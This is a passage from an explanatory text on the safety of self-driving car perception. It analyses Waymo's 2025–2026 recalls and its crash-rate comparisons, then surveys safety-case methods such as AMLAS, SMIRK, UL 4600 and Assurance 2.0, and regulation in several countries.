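Waymo traced the behaviour to a clash between two parts of its software. An older feature keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. The car had already detected and identified the bus and had stopped or begun to stop, so perception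 had worked and the fault was in prediction and planning.

The older feature had not caused this problem before the update, so miles driven with earlier versions did not reveal it. This illustrates why evidence for an old version does not automatically apply to a new one. Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

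Cars continued to pass school buses after the correction, and in at least one case the cause was different. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the clear morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

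Here the software had detected the bus but requested help in classifying the bus's state. It stopped and flagged its uncertainty, much as a good runtime monitor should, and the human fallback made the error. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented this. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that its cars have received no citations since March 2026.

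It is worrying that a majority of the incidents came after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced how often they happened. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, compared with about 40 school weeks since. If 10 incidents had happened in the first period and 30 in the second, three quarters would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by 40%. Without the total, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the actual change. Even a lower rate would not mean the remedy had succeeded, because it was meant to stop the behaviour. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district recorded 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

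### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo described the defect as the possibility that, on faster roads, its cars may slow but not stop after detecting such water.

The failure was mainly in the car's response to the water. The sensors had detected it, and the software had labelled it as potentially impassable. Cameras and lidar show the surface of water but not its depth, so perception cannot always tell whether a car can get through. The planner needs a rule for that uncertainty, and slowing down is the wrong rule if the car might lose control in deep water.

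Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to narrow the ODD without changing the software. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May. Restricting the ODD is quick and easy to check, but it protects only against floods that someone can predict from the forecast and the map.

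### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

The construction cases come closest to failures of perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that in Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April did not recognise signs announcing closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. It also reports that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a closed lane on 18 May by passing between the cones that marked it.

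Waymo states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs, which is a classification failure. For the Bay Area, Waymo said that the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software missed the zone, engineers need better training data or a better way of interpreting cones as a group. If it recognised the zone and still chose the closed lane as the safer option, the planner needs different priorities. Waymo changed both recognition and planning, and also made cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

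A car can detect every cone and still make such errors. Cones can stand a car's width apart, so software that treats each one only as a small obstacle may find a clear path between them. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars recalled that it sped up to 70 mph in the closed lane (The Washington Times, 2026). This account is consistent with the car not having recognised the closure, but does not prove it.

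Seven cars making a similar mistake on one day also shows how fleet errors differ from human errors. Some drivers misread a closure, for different reasons, while many others read it correctly. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat an error wherever the layout that caused it recurs.

Waymo had stopped its freeway service on 19 May. It resumed the service on 25 June, after the first cars had received the update, and the whole driverless fleet had the update by 29 June. Rivers reports that the cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Waymo had not finished a remedy for the November closed-lane recall by the end of that month. It has published too little about these incidents to establish whether the cars again failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and entered anyway.

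California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the department cited three cars in a construction zone near Burlingame and called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every other state too, but kept driving on ordinary streets.

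The department also cited a car that tried to get past a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it, often so that others can clear debris. The Waymo car evidently detected the police car, because it moved briefly onto the shoulder to overtake it. The software most likely treated the police car as a slow vehicle and did not recognise the manoeuvre as an order to stay back. This is an inference from how the Waymo car moved, as no official report has yet described what the software registered.

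### Officers and children out of view

The other November recall began with a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

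The car had sensed, detected and correctly interpreted the signal, so it would have passed a test on single images. Its mistake was to stop following the instruction once the officer went out of view. Trackers keep a hidden pedestrian's position in memory for a while, and a car should also keep a police officer's order in memory, but until someone cancels it. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

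In another case, the sensors may have had no view of the hazard until very late. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, which is investigating, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV while other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

If the child came into view only at the last moment, no detector could have reported them much sooner. The useful question is then whether the car was going slowly enough for a place where a child might run out. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 7 metres from 15 mph. A planner can choose the lower speed in response to the school, the crossing guard and the row of double-parked cars, which are all visible much earlier than the child.

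### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Despite these cases, Waymo's overall safety record is strong. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own comparison, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. An earlier comparison, cited in TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, covered 170 million miles and found 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries.

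The crash rate is easier to calculate for robotaxis than for human drivers. Companies must report injury crashes to NHTSA whoever caused them, and Waymo knows how far its cars drive. Waymo's researchers have explained in a series of papers how they estimate the human rate. They take police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, keep those involving passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and divide their number by an estimate of the miles that people drive there.

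They then make two corrections, one of them for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so they divide the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

The other correction is for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis drive three fifths of their miles in the centre, the fairer benchmark is 4.4, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of streets. Comparing the robotaxis with the 2.8 average would make them look worse than they are.

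### What critics object to

Some objections concern the size of the corrections. If every human injury crash were reported to the police, so that no correction for unreported crashes was needed, Waymo's rate would rise from 18% of the human rate to 18/0.68, or about 26%. The reduction would still be large, at 74% instead of 82%.

Other critics object to the human drivers used for comparison, who include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Many of them also drive old cars without automatic emergency braking. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, has instead compared robotaxis with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo has responded with two other comparisons. With the insurer Swiss Re, it counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than for human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than for recent models.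 It also simulated a driver who is always sober and attentive in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. The simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The insurance study is more convincing because it uses real claims and an insurer has its own reasons to get the figures right, but Waymo took part in both studies.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that Waymo has still driven too few miles to establish its death rate, as the earlier mileage calculations suggest. He also argues that a good average does not excuse negligent driving in a particular case. A human driver who passed a stopped school bus could not avoid a fine by citing years without a crash. Waymo has in practice accepted this point by issuing recalls and corrections.

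None of these objections comes close to explaining an 82% difference, so Waymo's fleet very probably injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets it serves. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds some independent support. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

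### What the average leaves out

A low injury rate is also good evidence that perception works well in common conditions. Cars in cities meet pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles on nearly every mile, so a fleet that often failed to detect them would soon have a bad safety record. However, the injury rate reflects the performance of the whole system, and a cautious planner or a second sensor can make up for a weak detector.

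Failures in rare situations barely affect the total number of injury crashes. Suppose that comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194 for Waymo. If a flaw in recognising closed lanes caused ten more, the total would be 204 and the reduction would be about 81%. Most of the incidents behind the recalls would not change the figure at all, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone has not had an injury crash.

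The lack of injuries in those incidents is weak evidence of safety. Even if the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November were independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident. They were probably not independent, since three happened on one day. Waymo's comparison doesn't include them because it ends in June. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed may also encounter workers on foot.

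An assessor needs a failure rate per encounter to judge perception in a rare situation. For school buses, this means knowing how many times a Waymo car came upon a bus with its stop arm out, how many times it failed to stay stopped, and the same figures for human drivers on the same streets. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the filing gives no rates.

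Before California lifts the freeway ban, Waymo has to demonstrate that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. A lower crash rate on city streets would not demonstrate this. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000 would take about 3,000 separate closures without a mistake, all with the corrected software. Waymo would have to test the cars on these closures on test tracks, in simulation or on freeways in other states with a safety driver on board.

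## Building and judging the safety case

Driving past 3,000 lane closures without a mistake would answer one question about one hazard. Before releasing a car, a company has to combine such results with miss rates, proofs, monitor records and crash data, and explain why they are enough. It does this in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

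### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 at night". Evidence is a record that others can check, such as a test report, and the argument explains why that record supports the claim. Engineers split a broad claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. Part of a case might read:

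- Claim: on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, the car fails to stop for fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who are in its path and visible from 40 metres.
  - Sub-claim 1: a car that detects the pedestrian within 12 frames has room to stop. Evidence: the braking calculation and brake tests.
  - Sub-claim 2: the detector takes longer than 12 frames for fewer than one pedestrian in 2,000. Evidence: counts of separate encounters on test drives.
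  - Sub-claim 3: the planner fails to brake for fewer than one in 2,000 of the pedestrians reported to it. Evidence: closed-loop tests.

The top claim can be false even if all three sub-claims are true. The tracker works between the detector and the planner, and no sub-claim covers a pedestrian whom the detector reports and the tracker then loses. The team's confidence that every sub-claim holds also falls as the number of sub-claims grows. If the team is 95% confident in each of the three, its confidence in all of them together may be as low as 85%, and a real safety case has dozens of sub-claims.

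Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses throughout. A "goal" holds a claim, a "strategy" explains how the team splits that claim into smaller ones, and a "solution" points to the evidence. Other shapes hold the context, assumptions and justifications, and a marker shows which goals still lack support. The context limits everything beneath it, so a goal set in the context of dry city streets does not support a claim about motorways in rain, however good the evidence.

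Teams can reuse the structure of an argument as a pattern, with blanks for the details of the new system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reuse can be dangerous when the pattern does not fit the new system.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method of this kind for learned software comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide both a process and a set of patterns. The process has six stages, each of which ends with a piece of the argument:

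1. Scoping: describe the component, the car and the ODD, and decide which of the car's safety requirements the component must meet.
2. Requirements: translate these into measurable requirements on the model's performance and on its robustness to changes such as rain or glare.
3. Data: state what the data must contain, then collect three separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
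4. Learning: train the model, record the reasons for each design choice and check the model on the internal test data.
5. Verification: test the model on data that played no part in its development, or prove properties of it.
6. Deployment: put the model into the whole system and check that the car still meets the safety requirements.

In the third stage, Paterson and colleagues require the data to be relevant to the ODD, complete in the conditions they cover, balanced between classes and accurately labelled. The stages also feed back into one another. If verification shows that the detector fails in glare, the team may have to rewrite a requirement and collect more data.

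AMLAS covers one learned component, so it assumes that engineers have already worked out the right requirements for the vehicle. None of its six stages catches an error in those requirements. Paterson and colleagues also concentrate on models that learn from labelled examples before release, and they do not cover generative models such as large language models.

### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

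Carmakers seldom publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a pedestrian emergency-braking system so that they could publish everything, including the code, the data and all 34 documents that AMLAS calls for. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever putting it in a real car.

Its ODD is deliberately small: one car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straightforward rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image around the box is unfamiliar. Simple rules then check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in the air. The car brakes only after these checks.

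The filter exists because needless braking is also dangerous. In its hazard analysis, the team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but judged that the driver could still brake. A driver can do little when the car brakes hard for a traffic cone.

For final verification, the team used 208,884 images of figures and shapes not used in training. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model ran the tests. The table gives the main results for the detector alone and with the filter.

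| Measure | Limit in the test | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position and process at least 10 images a second. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds, about half the time allowed. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met every requirement.

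### Where the SMIRK argument is weakest

The last row of the table contradicts the written requirement. Under that requirement, the detector must miss the pedestrian in no more than one frame in 99% of five-frame runs, so at most 1% of runs may fail. The test allowed 3%, and the measured figure was 2.3%, so SMIRK fails its own requirement on the verification data. Without the filter, it would meet that requirement but make twice as many false detections as permitted.

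The filter's misses also fall mostly on one figure, a construction worker who is the only adult man in the verification data. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and adding the filter raised that to 2,600. For the woman, the number rose only from 74 to 87. The training data contained no construction workers, so the filter probably treated his clothes as unfamiliar. All 2,762 misses that the filter added, across all figures, were within 50 metres of the car, where braking matters most.

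The effect on braking could be larger than the percentages indicate, because once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. The 2,546 extra images in which the system missed the worker could come from a few dozen of his 616 simulated scenarios or be spread across all of them. The published totals count images, so they don't show which, but a count of encounters would.

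SMIRK also performs poorly on pedestrians partly cut off by the edge of the image. With the filter on, it missed them in 226 of 1,031 images (22%), although it is required to perform adequately in every situation within the ODD. The team records this in its log of known errors but still counts the robustness requirements as met.

The whole system then drove 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. It started to brake in all 25 and hit the pedestrian in two. In both, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres away, so a collision was hard to avoid. Both runs count as passes because the top requirement is only to begin braking when a collision is imminent, not to avoid it.

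In one of the two collisions, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second and the pedestrian was running towards it from 20 metres away. SMIRK is recorded as braking from the first possible frame, yet the car hit the pedestrian about a second later at 15.99 metres per second. The brakes evidently worked in the other collision, where they cut the speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. A reviewer should ask why the car barely slowed in the first collision, since a delay between the decision to brake and the braking itself would affect every other scenario.

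Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample, 25 successes would only put an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate. All the evidence also comes from one simulator, whose scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds. The "not a pedestrian" examples are cones, cubes and similar shapes, with no dogs, statues or posters. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their main lesson is that a safety case takes a lot of effort, since even one pedestrian on an empty road led to a large one.

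### UL 4600, Waymo and Assurance 2.0

AMLAS helps a team argue that a detector is safe. UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who support it. The standard lists the topics that a safety case must address, along with common pitfalls, and requires an independent assessment. The developer chooses the methods and the pass marks, and must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements from the road that would show a claim to be false. Suppose the developer claims that the tracker loses a visible pedestrian less than once in 10,000 miles. If the fleet's logs show a higher rate, the developer has to correct the car or the argument, even if nobody was hurt.

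In 2023, Waymo described its approach to building a safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and Waymo sorts hazards into three layers: the vehicle's hardware and architecture, its driving behaviour, and its operation in service. A later account lists 12 acceptance criteria for a software release, including the predicted risk of collisions and the car's behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo has published the method and a good deal of crash data, so outsiders can judge whether it examines the right subjects. Without the complete case, which Waymo has not published, they can't judge whether the evidence on each subject is sufficient.

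Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to make the reasoning itself stricter. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply it to self-driving cars. Each step in the argument has to be one of five kinds:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, for example by turning "acceptably safe" into a maximum injury rate.
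- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent one, such as replacing "the car is safe" with "the car meets its requirements".
- Decomposition splits a claim, for example into day, night and rain.
- Calculation derives a number, such as a bound on the miss rate from the 3/n rule.
- Evidence incorporation turns a test result into a claim about the car.

If a step in the argument needs support, a side claim has to justify it. For example, replacing "is safe" with "meets its requirements" is valid only if the requirements are complete and correct, so the team has to argue separately that they are. Anyone can also attach a defeater, which is a reason a step may be wrong. "Fog impairs the camera and the lidar together" would be a defeater for the claim that one sensor detects what the other misses. The team must answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

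Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, add a template meant to make a case complete. It divides the work into requirements, testing and operation after release, and then into 15 stages. The team checks each stage for missing evidence under six headings borrowed from factory quality control, such as people, methods and materials (here, the data), which makes 90 checks in all. The template is good for exposing neglected work, such as a test tool that nobody validated, but it is less suited to finding neglected hazards, because a team can complete all 90 checks without considering a pedestrian half hidden by a van.

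| Approach | Scope | Provision for doubt | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | One learned component | Feedback between stages, log of known errors | The method, and the full case for SMIRK |
| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous vehicle | Listed pitfalls, independent assessment, indicators from the road | The standard, but seldom a company's case |
| Waymo's approach | Waymo's own service | Internal review before each release | The method and crash data |
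| Assurance 2.0 | Any safety claim | Written defeaters and side claims | The method and Chen and colleagues' template |

A company could combine them by using UL 4600 for the list of subjects, AMLAS for the detector and defeaters throughout.

### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the crash, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage this mistake, because a team told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking once the document is convincing. She recommends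 that engineers look for ways the system can cause harm.

Defenders reply that the fault lies in how people write safety cases, and that defeaters and independent assessors correct for it. They also point to the lack of an alternative. Chen and colleagues note that a developer of end-to-end models can't rely on meeting standards alone, because few validated standards for the technology exist. Somebody therefore has to make an argument for learned perception, and critics can at least challenge one that is written down.

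The reply is only partly convincing. People who overlooked a hazard may also fail to write a defeater about it, and Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved. Independent reviewers can also make mistakes. SMIRK's verifiers worked for a separate company but accepted the 3% limit in place of the written 1%. Because the team published everything, any reader can find that error. A developer who wants real criticism should therefore give reviewers the raw results, pay them to find faults and let them publish their findings.

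### Faults to look for

The table lists faults that can undermine a perception safety case, with a way to look for each.

| Fault | How to look for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the wrong ODD | Compare the speed, roads, light and weather in each test with those in the top claim | Motorway tests in support of city driving |
| Evidence for an older version | Match the software version on every result with the version to be released | Waymo's cars began to pass school buses after an update |
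| Assumed independence | Find every place where the team multiplies probabilities or treats frames as trials, and ask for data on joint failures | Camera and lidar in the same fog |
| A limit that changes between documents | Put the requirement, the test plan and the result side by side | SMIRK's 1% and 3% |
| An average that hides a group | Ask for the misses and the number of encounters in each group | SMIRK's construction worker |
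| A safeguard with side effects | Ask for every result again with all safeguards running | SMIRK's filter |
| A fallback that is not there | Ask who acts on an alarm and how much time they have | A case that relies on a driver, reused for a driverless car |
| No contrary evidence | Ask for failed tests, rejected objections and near misses | A case in which every test passed |

A reviewer should begin with the first two checks, because they need little expertise and can invalidate most of the evidence. If some results come from an older version, the team must explain which still apply and why. Lee and colleagues, who write about AI systems in general, point out that when a product is built on another company's model, the supplier may change the model without the product owner having any control, and the version the owner assured then no longer exists. A carmaker should therefore insist on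 a fixed version and reopen the case before accepting a new one.

### When there is no detector to test

SMIRK's rates of missed and false detections come from comparing the detector's boxes with the pedestrian's known position. An end-to-end model that outputs only a driving path produces no boxes to compare, so nobody can calculate its miss rate, and the AMLAS requirements must apply to the path instead.

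Engineers can still test whether such a model responds to a pedestrian by simulating the same scene with and without the person. If the model plans the same path at the same speed both times, and that path runs through the place where the person stands, it has effectively missed them. Engineers can then move the person closer to the car in steps to find the distance at which the plan first changes, and compare that with the stopping distance. The test can't distinguish a model that failed to detect the pedestrian from one that detected them but predicted they would move away, and the two faults need different corrections.

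Intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, restore some of that information because engineers can again count missed pedestrians. But these counts support a claim about the car only if the planner uses the list. In a jointly trained network, the path may depend on internal signals that bypass the list, so the path could be dangerous even when the list is perfect. Engineers could check for such a bypass by deleting an object from the list and seeing whether the path changes.

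A separate rule-based check can strengthen the safety case. For example, a short program could reject any path that passes too close to a group of laser points on the road. Engineers can specify this program exactly, test its boundaries and perhaps prove that it never lets such a path through. They then don't have to show that the network is as reliable, because the check will stop some of its errors. Because the check relies on clustering, it can miss a distant pedestrian or stop the car for a plastic bag. It also can't interpret a sign, a row of cones or a police officer's gesture.

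### Driving models that take instructions

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and text, such as a passenger's instruction, and produce both driving actions and written explanations. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines SimLingo, a camera-only model of this kind that drives in the CARLA simulator. A passenger might tell a car driven by such a model to reverse when someone is behind it, a hazard that older safety cases did not have to consider.

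Yu and colleagues began with a standard hazard analysis, which covers only what can go wrong, and added "safe events", in which the car should follow instructions. They considered nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking, making a U-turn and reversing. From these they drew two patterns, one arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it accepts adequate ones. A car needs to satisfy both, because one that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but could not complete a journey.

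These patterns do not replace the missing detector output. If the car fails to detect an approaching vehicle, it will classify "overtake now" as safe and follow the instruction. The argument about instructions therefore depends on a claim about perception. The SimLingo case includes a goal that the system processes camera information properly, but Yu and colleagues concentrate on the instruction goals. They leave ambiguous or hostile instructions and inconsistencies between the inputs to later work.

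Assessors can compare a model's written explanation, such as "slowing for the pedestrian on the right", with the scene. However, the explanation is another output of the network and may not describe what caused the action. Assessors can test this by removing the pedestrian from the scene and checking whether the explanation and the car's speed both change. Until a developer has shown that they do so reliably, the explanation is weak evidence of what the car detected and a poor substitute for a list of objects.

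### What authorities require before approval

Countries differ in whether an official examines any of this before the car reaches the road.

| Place | Main rule | What a company must do first |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane keeping on motorways | Pass an audit of its safety documents, track tests and a road test |
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Pass an assessment of its safety concept and safety management, and tests; then report on the cars in service |
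| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Obtain authorisation for the vehicle, with a named company responsible for how it drives |
| China | Pilot scheme for Levels 3 and 4, opened in November 2023 | Apply together with the company that will use the cars, pass tests and a safety assessment, and keep to designated roads |
| US | No federal approval before sale | Certify that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and obtain state permits where a state requires them |

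The UN rules apply in countries that adopt them, including the EU's members, the UK and Japan. Regulation 157 contains one of the few official requirements about pedestrians. The car must avoid hitting an unobstructed person who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. This requirement covers the outcome, so the manufacturer can choose how the car detects the person.

In January 2026, the responsible working party approved a draft of a broader UN regulation for automated driving and submitted it for a vote planned for June. The regulation is built around a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, and monitoring after release. Governments have six months to object to a new UN regulation after they are notified of its adoption, so no car could hold an approval under this one by early December 2026.

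The EU's 2022 regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the rate for human drivers in America that Kalra and Paddock used. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to show that it had met the target. No developer could do that before approval, so authorities have to rely on the safety case and then on reports from vehicles in service. As adopted, the regulation capped production at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, which limits the harm if the safety case is wrong.

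British law requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher bar than the average driver. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses before then. China's industry ministry gave its first two Level 3 approvals in December 2025, both only for particular roads. One allowed speeds of up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and the other allowed up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

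In the United States, UL 4600 is voluntary, and a company can sell a self-driving car without showing a safety case to any federal official. A car that does not meet the federal standards, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public, and it can restrict them later, as it did with Waymo's freeway service. Federal regulators mostly see the evidence after something has gone wrong. NHTSA had counted nine crashes before it asked Tesla how many of its training examples contained fog, glare or dust.
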